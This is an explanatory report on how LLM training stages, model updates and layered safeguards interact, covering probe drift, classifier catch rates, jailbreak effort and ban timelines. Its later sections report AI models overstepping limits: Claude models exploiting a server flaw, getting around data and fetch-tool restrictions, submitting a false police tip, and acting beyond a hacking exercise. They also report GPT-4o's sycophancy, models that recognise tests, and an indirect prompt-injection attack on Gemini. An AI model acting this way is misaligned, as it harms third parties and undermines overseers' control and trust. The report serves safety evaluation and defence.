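OLMo 3 is an open model family whose developers released a checkpoint from each main training stage. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter versions on harmful requests from two public collections, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate. The Instruct branch answers directly, while the Think branch writes out its reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of final answers that a judge model classified as unsafe.

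| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained base | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Preference optimisation | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

In three of the four columns, unsafe answers fall, rise and fall again. In the fourth, Instruct on AILuminate, they keep rising after fine-tuning, and the final model gives about twice as many unsafe answers as the fine-tuned one. A developer who tested only the first and last checkpoints would see a large improvement in every column and miss the loss of safety in between.

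Some of the smaller changes may be noise. When Latif and colleagues retested the fine-tuned Instruct model with the same settings, its unsafe rate on SORRY-Bench was 3.9% instead of 3.0%. This 0.9-point difference is as large as the difference between the fine-tuned and final Instruct models on the same test. The rise during preference optimisation is better supported, because it appears in all four columns and under SORRY-Bench's own judge.

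Even so, the table can't show that preference optimisation causes unsafe answers. Each stage changed the training data, the objective and the method together, and the released models followed only one order. Each stage also built on the effects of earlier ones. The comparison between branches has the same problem, since Think and Instruct differed in training data as well as answering style.

The name of a training stage is a poor guide to its effect on safety. Five other OLMo 3 models went through reinforcement learning directly from the base model, each with a different objective. The share of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench ranged from 10.3% for the model trained to follow instructions to 55.7% for the one trained on general tasks, compared with 39.0% for the base model.

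To isolate a cause, researchers have to train models along several paths from a common starting point. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) does this, although it studies values rather than refusals. All its models begin with supervised fine-tuning. Some stop there, some add either preference optimisation or reinforcement learning, and others add both, in either order. Comparing the five paths separates the effect of a step from the effect of its position. Repeating each path with several seeds would also show how much of the difference is due to chance.

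### Testing after every step

Developers should run the same safety and usefulness tests after every training step, then again on the exact compressed model they serve. The tests after each step show which step reduced safety or usefulness. Only the final test covers the weights that users will reach, so a developer that offers several compressed versions has to test each one. The final test also guards against deliberate tampering, since researchers have built models that behave well at full precision and badly once quantised.

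Testers also need to confirm which model they are testing. Han checked which model produced each result on social bias, but did not do this for the results on investment warnings and could not verify those afterwards. If a connection is left pointing at the wrong model, the answers still look normal, so the mistake would not show up in the data.

Fixed tests are fairly easy to run. Latif and colleagues used 1,636 prompts per checkpoint, so a pipeline with a base model, three later stages and a quantised version would need 8,180 answers, each scored by a judge. A test of false refusals would add more. Developers can save the more demanding adaptive attacks for the final model and for any checkpoint where a score drops sharply. Not all developers run even the fixed tests after each stage, and the *Rufus-Air* developers acknowledge that they did not track the same set of benchmarks throughout.

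Trying different orders takes far more compute. Three steps can run in six orders, and three seeds for each would take 18 full training sequences. Five steps have 120 orders. It is more practical to save a checkpoint before each step. If refusals fall after a step, the developer can go back and change that step, or swap it with an adjacent one, without repeating the whole sequence. Swapping unlearning and quantisation takes relatively little compute because neither requires a new round of pretraining.

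It is unclear how far these findings apply to the largest models. The final-window experiment used models with one billion parameters, and the effect nearly vanished with longer pretraining. Most of the other results come from models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and Han's 27-billion-parameter model had only one run per order. Refusals can disappear during the development of a leading model, as SecureBio found when an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra almost stopped refusing requests to evade DNA screening, but that case does not show which training step was responsible. Companies that keep intermediate checkpoints could find out by running old safety tests on them, without training anything new.

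## How changes to the model alter the safeguards around it

A developer who retrains a model often keeps the rest of the stack as it was. The filters, classifiers and probes run the same code with the same thresholds, but their results can still change, depending on what each of them reads:

| Safeguard | What it reads | What a change to the model can alter |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only input filter | The user's request | Not its verdicts, only how many of the requests it blocks would have led to harm |
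| Output classifier | The drafted answer | The mix of answers it receives, and so its measured catch rate |
| Activation probe | The model's internal activations | What the numbers mean, and so potentially every verdict |

An input filter's component score carries over to a new model as long as people keep sending the same requests, but its value to the stack may change. On Llama-2, for instance, most of the prompts that Alotaibi and Ahmed's middle-layer probe blocked would have failed without it. A text filter can be similarly redundant in front of a model that refuses readily.

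### Probes after a model update

A probe is usually a simple classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned number and adds up the results. Fine-tuning can change how the model encodes the difference between a harmful and a harmless request. The model may still represent that difference, but a sum that uses the old learned numbers no longer measures it.

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how often this happens. Duan trained probes on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, froze the probes, and ran them on quantised and fine-tuned versions of the same models. The four tasks were detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that resemble them. Duan scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is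 chance and 1 is perfect). A fall of 0.05 or more counted as a large drop, and a score below 0.70 as a failure.

| Update | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation, all methods | 1.9% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning through a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| The same, with the added weights merged into the model | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| LoRA on a model already quantised to 4 bits | 53.8% | 13.8% |

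Quantisation barely affected these probes, although it can restore unlearned knowledge and weaken refusals. A probe can therefore stay accurate while the model's behaviour gets worse, and the reverse is also possible. The probes for personal information had large drops in 57.1% of cases, compared with only 7.9% for the probes that separate unsafe requests from safe lookalikes, even though some of the updates had trained the model's refusals.

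The AUC can also understate the damage. For harmful requests, it fell by a median of only 0.024. But at a threshold that flags 1% of harmless requests, the share of harmful requests caught fell by a median of 10 percentage points. Developers usually run their probes at thresholds like this.

The probes were fairly easy to repair. Retraining them on the updated model recovered most of their lost accuracy, so the model still contained the information they needed. In a separate test, mapping the new activations back onto the old ones, which requires no new labels, repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The main table covers 2,520 combinations of model, task, update, layer and training sample, but they come from only two models and twelve updates, so the percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent results.

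Some developers train the model against a probe, penalising activations that the probe flags. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways to do this: keeping the probe frozen, updating it continually as the model changes, and fitting a new one from scratch after each model update. A probe used this way is a poor final test because the model may have learned to avoid being flagged without behaving better. Research in 2026 also found that training changes how much of a model's written reasoning a monitor can follow.

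### A lower catch rate in a safer system

An output classifier doesn't use the model's activations, so it scores a given answer the same way after the model changes. Its measured catch rate can still fall sharply, because safety training tends to remove the harmful answers that were easiest to catch.

Suppose testers send a model 1,000 harmful requests and it answers 500 of them. The classifier catches 95% of the 400 answers that are openly harmful and 40% of the 100 that are disguised. The developer then improves the safety training, which eliminates most of the openly harmful answers but few of the disguised ones.

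| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Openly harmful answers | 400 | 40 |
| Disguised harmful answers | 100 | 80 |
| Answers the classifier blocks | 380 + 40 = 420 | 38 + 32 = 70 |
| Catch rate | 84% | 58% |
| Harmful answers that reach the user | 80 | 50 |

The classifier's overall catch rate fell because two-thirds of the harmful answers it receives are now disguised, which makes them harder to catch. It is still exactly as accurate as before on each kind of answer, and fewer harmful answers reach the user.

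A composition estimate understates the risk here. The retrained model answers 12% of harmful requests, and the classifier's last measured miss rate was 16%. Multiplying these rates predicts that about 19 of every 1,000 harmful requests will produce a harmful answer that reaches the user, but the true number is 50. Safety training and the classifier both do badly on disguised answers, which is the shared difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

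False alarms also become a larger share of what the classifier blocks. If it blocks 1,000 harmless answers both before and after the retraining, the proportion of correct blocks falls from 30% to 7%. A team that reviews blocked conversations might conclude that the classifier has become oversensitive and raise its threshold, which would let more of the disguised answers through.

Developers can avoid this mistake by reporting the catch rate for each kind of answer, next to the number of harmful answers that get past the whole stack. Running the classifier on saved answers from the old model would confirm that the classifier itself hasn't changed. Even the separate catch rates can shift, though, because real safety training may also alter the disguised answers, as in the GPT-6.2 Astra variant that replaced dangerous sequences with harmless ones but kept helping with the evasion.

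### Adversarial training and a warning on Gemini

Few published experiments test a training-time safeguard and a runtime safeguard both separately and together. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), comes close. It describes attacks in which attackers hide text in a calendar event to make the assistant pass on the user's passport number. The runtime safeguard was a warning not to reveal private information, placed after the untrusted text. The training-time safeguard was adversarial training of Gemini 2.5 on attacks that had worked on earlier versions.

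The table shows results for an adaptive attack in which another model keeps rewriting the hidden text. Each figure is the share of test conversations in which the best text from this search worked.

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with adversarial training | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The warning accounted for nearly all of the drop in attack success. Moving to the newer model lowered attack success by 5.4 points without the warning and 4.6 points with it, an interaction contrast of only 0.8 points. But the newer model stopped 5% of successful attacks without the warning and 43% with it. Multiplying the separate effects predicts a 10.2% success rate for attacks on the newer model with the warning, and the measured rate was 6.2%. The warning may work better on the newer model, but a four-point gap could also come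 from chance in the search.

These four figures don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Gemini 2.5 is also a more capable model. Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably offset some of the training's benefit against attacks written in natural language. Separating the two effects would require testing a version of Gemini 2.5 without adversarial training, both with and without the warning. The scenario was also a hard test of the training, which had excluded the calendar tool. With email, which the training had included, the same attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 53.6%.

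The researchers also used the warning to create the training examples. They reran successful attacks with the warning in place and kept answers in which the model ignored the attack. This trained Gemini 2.5 to answer as though the warning were present. The training did not make the warning redundant, however, because attack success on Gemini 2.5 was still 94.6% without it.

Another attack, which adds random-looking text to the hidden instruction, succeeded 98.6% of the time on Gemini 2.0 but never on Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues had expected a filter for improbable text to be useful only against that attack, so the same filter would have little left to catch on the newer model.

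The success rate of 1,799 prompts written to defeat Gemini 2.0 fell from 92% to 18% on Gemini 2.5. A developer who tested an updated stack only by replaying these old attacks would have badly overestimated the improvement. The warning could also stop the assistant from sharing information with someone the user trusts, so a low attack success rate is not enough to decide whether to deploy it.

### Filtered training data and a search tool

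Changes to the product can also weaken a safeguard that developers built into the model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove documents about potentially dangerous biology. Their stricter filter removed 8–9% of documents. The models trained on filtered data knew much less about the subject and showed no apparent loss of other abilities. They also resisted learning it through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text.

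The researchers then wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and posed each question with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. A search tool could therefore supply much of what the filter had removed, so a developer who adds one weakens the training-time safeguard without changing any weights.

O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles the model's activations when it processes harmful material. Ordinary fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't restore the knowledge missing from filtered models. Filtered models could still use that knowledge when a passage supplied it, but circuit breaking interfered with this. Models with both safeguards resisted questions that came with the answer and also did better against several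 other attacks.

None of the models withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The safeguards covered each other's weaknesses only when the attacker used one method at a time. The combined attack requires access to the weights, so it mainly concerns models that anyone can download. For models that a company hosts, O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving only trusted users access to databases of sensitive knowledge. The data filter's protection against a particular user would then depend on that user's tool permissions.

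Circuit breaking may also stop an existing probe from working, because it aims to erase linearly encoded information about harmful content from the activations, and simple probes read this kind of information. However, a new probe might easily recognise the scrambled activations. Duan's twelve updates did not include circuit breaking, so they give no estimate of its effect on probes.

### Effects on risks that a defence does not target

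Safety training can also create new work for the rest of the stack by making the model worse in some other respect. Meng, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *One Risk Down, Another Up*, looked for such side effects with a method they call CrossRiskEval. They compared 32 defended models with their undefended originals on nine measures of safety, fairness and privacy. Each model had a defence against one of these three kinds of risk, and the researchers measured the change in the other two:

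relative change = (risk after − risk before) / risk before × 100%

They ran each comparison five times and used a paired t-test. They counted a statistically significant rise in an untargeted risk as a conflict, a significant fall as a synergy, and anything else as inconclusive. They left 26 comparisons out of the totals because the risk was close to zero both before and after.

| Models | Evaluations | Conflicts | Synergies | Inconclusive |
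|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 defended by the researchers | 97 | 42 | 37 | 18 |
| 14 released by other developers | 69 | 41 | 8 | 20 |
| All | 166 | 83 | 45 | 38 |

Of the 166 evaluations, 128 (77.1%) showed a significant effect, compared with about eight expected by chance at the 5% threshold. Conflicts outnumbered synergies almost entirely because of the released models, which differ in their base models and training. Among the researchers' own models, conflicts and synergies were nearly balanced, and the direction depended on the defence's target. Fairness defences produced 22 conflicts and 8 synergies, while safety defences produced 9 conflicts and 17 synergies.

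A statistically significant effect can be small. One safety defence raised the leakage of email addresses by 3.75% in one model and by 60.1% in another, and both count as conflicts. The five runs used the same trained models and varied only the randomness in their answers. The t-test therefore shows that two particular models differ, but not that training the defence again would produce the same difference.

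Any fine-tuning can disturb a model, so for four cases in which a risk had risen, the researchers fine-tuned the original model on school mathematics instead. They matched the learning rate, number of steps, batch size and general method of updating the weights.

| Defence and model | Untargeted risk | Change with the defence | Change with mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy unlearning, Llama-3.2-1B | Complying with harmful requests | +35.2% | −5.8% |
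| Bias reduction, Llama-3.2-1B | Poor judgement about privacy | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Bias reduction, Llama-3.1-8B | Poor judgement about privacy | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Bias reduction by a different method, Gemma-2-2B | Complying with harmful requests | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The mathematics training never accounted for the whole rise, but in two cases it produced roughly a third of it. Some of the other 79 conflicts may therefore be side effects of fine-tuning that have little to do with the defence.

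Whether testers noticed a conflict depended on how they tested. After a safety defence called Safe Unlearning, a version of Mistral showed no change when testers asked for private information directly. In an extraction test, where they gave it real pairs of names and email addresses and asked it to complete another, leakage rose by 60.1%. On Llama-3.2-1B, the same defence improved the direct test result by 31.4% but worsened the extraction test result by 13.0%. The direct test measures whether the model refuses, which safety training is designed to improve. The extraction test measures whether the model still reproduces an address it has memorised, and its prompt may not look like one the model should refuse.

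Meng and colleagues traced part of the problem to individual neurons that pushed the targeted and untargeted risks in opposite directions. In five cases, they repeated the defence training with 52 to 165 of these neurons frozen. Each time, this removed at least 35% of the rise in untargeted risk, and the defence still met its original target.

CrossRiskEval excludes filters and other system-level safeguards, so it doesn't measure how two safeguards work together, but it does show what runtime safeguards may have to handle. If a new round of safety training makes a model leak more personal data, a privacy filter behind it will have more leaks to catch. A privacy probe might also become less reliable, because Duan found these probes the most fragile after fine-tuning. The two findings come from different models and training methods, so a developer would have to test for both effects in the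 same model to know whether they occur together.

### Predicting conflicts pair by pair

Researchers studied conflicts between machine-learning defences before they turned to language models. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) reviewed this work and proposed Def\Con, a way to predict, without training anything, whether two defences will conflict. In that paper, a conflict means that one defence makes another less effective, whereas in CrossRiskEval it means that a single defence raises another risk.

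Def\Con considers two defences in the order in which developers apply them:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning on the training data, during training, or after training? If so, go to step 2. Otherwise, go to step 3.
2. Does the later defence change the whole model or the whole dataset? If so, predict a conflict, because it will overwrite the earlier one. If not, predict that they are compatible.
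3. Does the earlier defence rely on something that is normally a weakness? If not, predict that they are compatible.
4. Does the later defence remove that weakness? If so, predict a conflict. If not, predict that they are compatible.

A company that wants to be able to prove it owns an image classifier can train it to give a particular answer whenever a secret pattern appears. Attackers use the same technique to plant backdoors, so step 4 predicts a conflict if the company later fine-tunes the model to remove them. In Duddu and colleagues' experiment with ten types of clothing, the rate at which the model gave the trained answer to the secret pattern fell from 99.9% to 10.2%, about what guessing would give.

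Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight pairs that earlier researchers had tested, and 27 of 30 new pairs. The second result is less reassuring than it looks because only eight of the 30 pairs actually conflicted, and Def\Con missed three of those. Different settings later resolved one of the missed conflicts.

The other two missed conflicts resemble problems in a language model's safety stack. One was between fairness training and a "fingerprint", which identifies stolen copies of a model from its internal features. Duddu and colleagues suspect that the fairness training moved the decision boundaries the fingerprint depends on. A probe can fail after fine-tuning for much the same reason. None of Def\Con's four steps checks whether a later safeguard reads something that an earlier one changes.

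The other pair was adversarial training followed by pruning, which deletes some of the model's weights. Pruning cut accuracy on attacked images from 76.6% to 46.0% on one dataset and from 37.4% to zero on another. Def\Con checks for overwriting only when both defences act at the same stage, so it missed this case.

For three or more defences, Def\Con checks the pairs and predicts a conflict if it can't find an order that avoids one. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that larger combinations can introduce conflicts that no pair has. They tested only a few groups of three, all of which Def\Con had predicted would work. A third defence can also improve a pair that works badly together, as the injection remover did in Chen and colleagues' agent.

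All these tests used small image classifiers, and Def\Con does not predict how large a conflict will be or how much usefulness the model will lose. It also bases its predictions on the type of defence, regardless of the model, but Meng and colleagues found that the same method of preference optimisation worsened one measure of privacy judgement by 28.3% on Llama-3.2-1B and improved it by 8.9% on Llama-3.1-8B. A developer can answer Def\Con's four questions in a few minutes per pair of defences and use the predictions to decide which pairs to test first, but a prediction of compatibility does not justify skipping the test.

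## Testing the complete system before and after release

Testing safeguards in pairs still leaves most of the product untested. End-to-end tests can also find failures that involve one or more of the product's real tools, accounts, rate limits and human reviewers.

ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, had such a failure in July 2025. A team from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, found two conventional security flaws in it. The team first thought attackers couldn't exploit the flaws because the product's other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and this worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken control of the systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. According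 to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the problem within one business day. Testing only the model would have missed the software flaws, and conventional security reviewers would probably have dismissed them as harmless.

Tests that send one message at a time also miss attacks spread across many innocent-looking requests. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) considers an attacker who has a weak model with no safeguards and asks a strong, well-guarded model innocent-looking questions to get what the weak model can't provide. It defines misuse uplift as the increase in harmful tasks completed compared with the weak model alone. If the weak model completes 20 of 100 harmful tasks by itself and 45 with this help, the uplift is 25 points. The guarded model may never have received a request it should refuse, in which case a test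 that counts harmful replies would report no failures. Testers therefore need to count completed tasks and spread the requests over long conversations and several accounts, as an attacker would.

Rate limits, human review and bans are harder to test because they depend on time. To measure how fast reviewers respond, testers have to attack without warning them, including at night and on weekends.

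### A timeline model of detection and bans

How much harm an attacker can do depends partly on how much help they obtain before the developer bans them. Suppose each request has a probability *s* of producing a useful harmful answer and a probability *d* of raising a flag. The developer reviews an account after *k* flags, the review takes *T* days, and the attacker sends *r* requests a day. On average, the *k*th flag comes after *k*/*d* requests, and the attacker sends another *rT* during the review. So:

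useful answers per account = s · (k/d + rT)

Suppose an attacker sends 20 requests a day, of which 10% succeed and 25% raise a flag. The developer starts a review after five flags and takes two days to finish it. The attacker sends 20 requests before the fifth flag and 40 more before the ban, and gets six useful answers. A project that needs 30 answers would take about five accounts. The table shows the effect of changing one part of this invented stack at a time.

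| Stack | Requests before the ban | Useful answers per account | Accounts needed for 30 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 60 | 6 | 5 |
| Classifiers flag twice as many requests | 50 | 5 | 6 |
| Refusal training halves attack success | 60 | 3 | 10 |
| Rate limit of five requests a day | 30 | 3 | 10 |
| Immediate ban after the fifth flag | 20 | 2 | 15 |

Doubling the flag rate hardly helps, because two-thirds of the requests come during the review. An immediate ban helps most, but it also removes the human review that could catch a mistake. A hospital administrator who sends 20 harmless requests a day, 1% of which raise a flag, would reach five flags in about 25 days. The developer could let old flags expire, but that would also help a patient attacker.

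In the model, *s* and *d* stay constant, but in practice they change once an attacker finds a reliable jailbreak. If 90% of that attacker's requests succeed and only 2% raise a flag, they will have their 30 answers in under two days, long before any ban. The developer's best chance is to catch attackers earlier, while they are still developing the jailbreak and failing often, but someone who copies a finished jailbreak from the internet skips that stage.

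Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, carry this reasoning through to an estimate of harm. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) In their model, safeguards cost attackers time. A person who gets a given number of requests answered has the same chance of success as with an unprotected model but reaches that point later, and some people give up first. The expected harm per year is:

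R = a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the damage from a successful attempt, *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The uplift is *R* with the protected model minus *R* with no model.

In an invented example, 20 people a year attempt an attack, and 5% of those who persist long enough succeed. With an unprotected model, the work takes 10 weeks and 40% persist that long, so 0.4 attacks a year succeed. Safeguards that add 8 weeks reduce the share who persist to 10% and successful attacks to 0.1 a year. With no AI, the work takes 30 weeks, 2% persist, and 0.02 attacks a year succeed. The protected model therefore adds 0.08 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.38 for the unprotected one.

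Testers measure the added time by trying to fulfil a set of harmful requests with the stack in place. Constant bans would interrupt their search, so Clymer and colleagues suggest telling testers when they would have lost an account and adding a time penalty. A second team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past identity checks. This is practical, but the result is partly an estimate combined from separate tests, since nobody has tested bans and the other safeguards together.

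Developers can also use the model to estimate how quickly they must respond. Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, appearing after release. With their example settings, risk took three months to pass the acceptable limit, so a developer who always responds within one month would be in time. A month is far too slow when an attacker needs only a few days to cause large-scale harm, and Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem. They also call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, so it's more useful for finding out which delays matter than for producing a reliable risk figure.

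### Attack methods and the budget of attempts

A test's result also depends on who attacks and how many attempts they get. The table compares four common methods.

| Method | What it estimates | What a larger budget does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack set | Success of known attacks | Narrows the margin of error but finds no new attacks |
| Adaptive human testers | How much skilled effort a new attack takes | Raises the chance of a success, depending on skill and access |
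| Automated search | Success of one search algorithm with a given number of queries | Raises the success rate until the algorithm runs out of useful variations |
| Bug bounty | Whether anyone in a large group finds a flaw and reports it for the reward offered | Attracts more people and more reports |

Fixed test sets are mainly useful for comparing versions of a stack. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) report that standard attacks on one pipeline of safeguards succeeded 0% of the time, but attacks that targeted it as a pipeline succeeded 71% of the time. Automated search can work even against strong stacks. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, announced an automated technique that it says "generates universal jailbreaks against the best defended systems".

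Bug bounties can continue after release, and Anthropic runs private ones that cover flaws in its models. It is hard to calculate a success rate from bounty results because the developer seldom knows how many people tried or for how long. A month without reports could mean that the stack is strong or that the reward is too small. Clymer and colleagues also propose that the developer buy jailbreaks on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice attacker might pay.

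The number of attempts can change a score greatly. If each attempt on a goal succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The next table applies this formula to two invented stacks that both have an attack success rate of 0.1% when testers get one attempt per goal.

| Attempts per goal | Every goal has a 0.1% chance per attempt | A tenth of goals have a 1% chance, the rest none |
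|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 10% |

Two stacks can have the same single-attempt score even if one eventually fails on every goal and the other permanently protects 90% of them. Testers should report the attack success rate after several different numbers of attempts, so that readers can see whether it is still rising.

Large published totals also need careful interpretation. Raconteur, a business magazine, reports that UK AISI's evaluations of 22 anonymised models involved 1.8 million attempts and identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. That is roughly one harmful behaviour for every 29 attempts, but all 22 models were vulnerable.

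### Government tests of deployed safeguards

The most detailed public account of a government testing a full safety stack covers ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. UK AISI began attacking the two systems' safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025 and continued through their releases in July and August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, versions of the model with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also let them switch off some safeguards to examine the others, and disabled account bans. The two teams met about once a week. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards and UK AISI attacked again.

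UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product, correcting how it enforced its policies, and training its classifiers further. It also tested its monitors against the universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found. Some faults were in the product's configuration, which let harmful content enter or leave without triggering moderation. Testing a classifier alone would never reveal such a fault, because in the product the content doesn't reach the classifier.

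By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak against the full moderation system took sophisticated techniques and raised many flags. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. OpenAI argues that a real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing. This is plausible and fits the timeline model, but the testers worked with bans switched off. The write-up also gives no attack success rate or number of flags, so readers can't calculate how many accounts an attacker would need.

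UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* instead measures effort by how long AISI experts took to find a universal jailbreak. The table adds two results that AISI team members gave elsewhere, one in Davies's talk *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) and one in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story.

| System | Type of request | Expert time to a successful attack |
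|---|---|---|
| Leading system, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Another leading system, released six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| Model in Davies's talk | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, spring 2026 | Hacking | About 6 hours |

UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. In the first row, the testers used a publicly known weakness, while in the second they had to invent a new attack. UK AISI attributes the difference to faster repairs and added layers of protection, such as real-time monitoring. General capability seems to matter much less, since it explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks in a public competition.

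The third and fourth rows show why a stack can look strong in a system card and still fail publicly within hours of release. As Davies explains, companies focus on a narrow set of dangerous requests, and users then post other kinds of failures. An end-to-end result therefore applies only to the category of misuse the testers tried.

Times like these are also rough measures of safety. They come from one skilled team, and UK AISI notes that compliance with a request doesn't mean the answer was accurate or usable by a novice. It expects novices to take far longer, but many people can try to jailbreak a released product at once. Suppose a novice needs 700 hours on average, a hundred times as long as the expert, and every hour of searching has the same chance of success. If a thousand novices each spend one hour, the chance that at least one finds a jailbreak is about three in four, and anyone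 who finds one can publish it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pre-release tests of the whole system can still miss a failure if nobody measures the right outcome. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including ways to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

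OpenAI tested the combined model. Its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. But no test before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to launch because the users had responded well.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, and the update had just trained the model on ratings. A model that had learned to please people would be sycophantic and would also score well on the test. The training signal and the test therefore shared a weakness, as two safeguards can.

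The missing test is well established as a cause. An interaction between the changes probably contributed too, but this is less certain because OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no ablation. Training and testing eight versions of the model, one for each combination of the three named changes, could confirm the interaction.

OpenAI responded fairly quickly once the release had begun. It started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced the problem, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed many people to the problem. Small trials can also easily miss rare harms that affect many people at that scale. A problem that affects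 one user in 100,000 each week would reach about 5,000 people a week but have only a one in ten chance of appearing in a week-long trial with 10,000 users.

### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four kinds of failure by Claude models that occurred when nobody was attacking them. The models ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages.

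Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and the model submitted a made-up sighting to a police department's page for tips about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model submitted the tip on July 18, Anthropic discovered it on September 28, and the police heard about it in early October. The police system had marked the tip as spam, so nobody investigated it, but the department called the delay "unacceptable".

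Weak components explain this case better than an interaction between safeguards does. The instructions had a gap, the model did not recognise that submitting a false homicide tip was wrong, and no system-level safeguard stopped it. In most of the other cases, the model worked around an obstacle instead of stopping, which points to a weakness in its training. Anthropic acknowledged that alignment training alone is not yet sufficient. Monitoring was also inadequate, since discovery took 72 days. The published details are limited, but none suggests that one safeguard undermined another.

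Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations and built new tools that blocked every case in the report when tested. This check is useful but covers only known failures. Anthropic had already described a faster protection in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a classifier that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If it works as described, *T* in the timeline model is close to zero for the actions it recognises.

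These events happened during evaluations and internal use, so they can't give a failure rate for the products customers use. The same applies to a more serious incident at UK AISI. In 9 of 43 runs of a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, and that the model ran without the cyber safeguards Anthropic uses on general releases. The 21% rate is alarming as a measure of the model's own behaviour, but the test could not show how many of those actions the full stack would have stopped.

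Pre-release tests of the model alone may not predict such behaviour either. Claude Haiku 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic did not report full results from one set of extreme scenarios because it did not trust them to represent what the model would do in reality. Monitoring after release partly avoids this problem, since the situations are real.

### Comparing predictions with what happens in production

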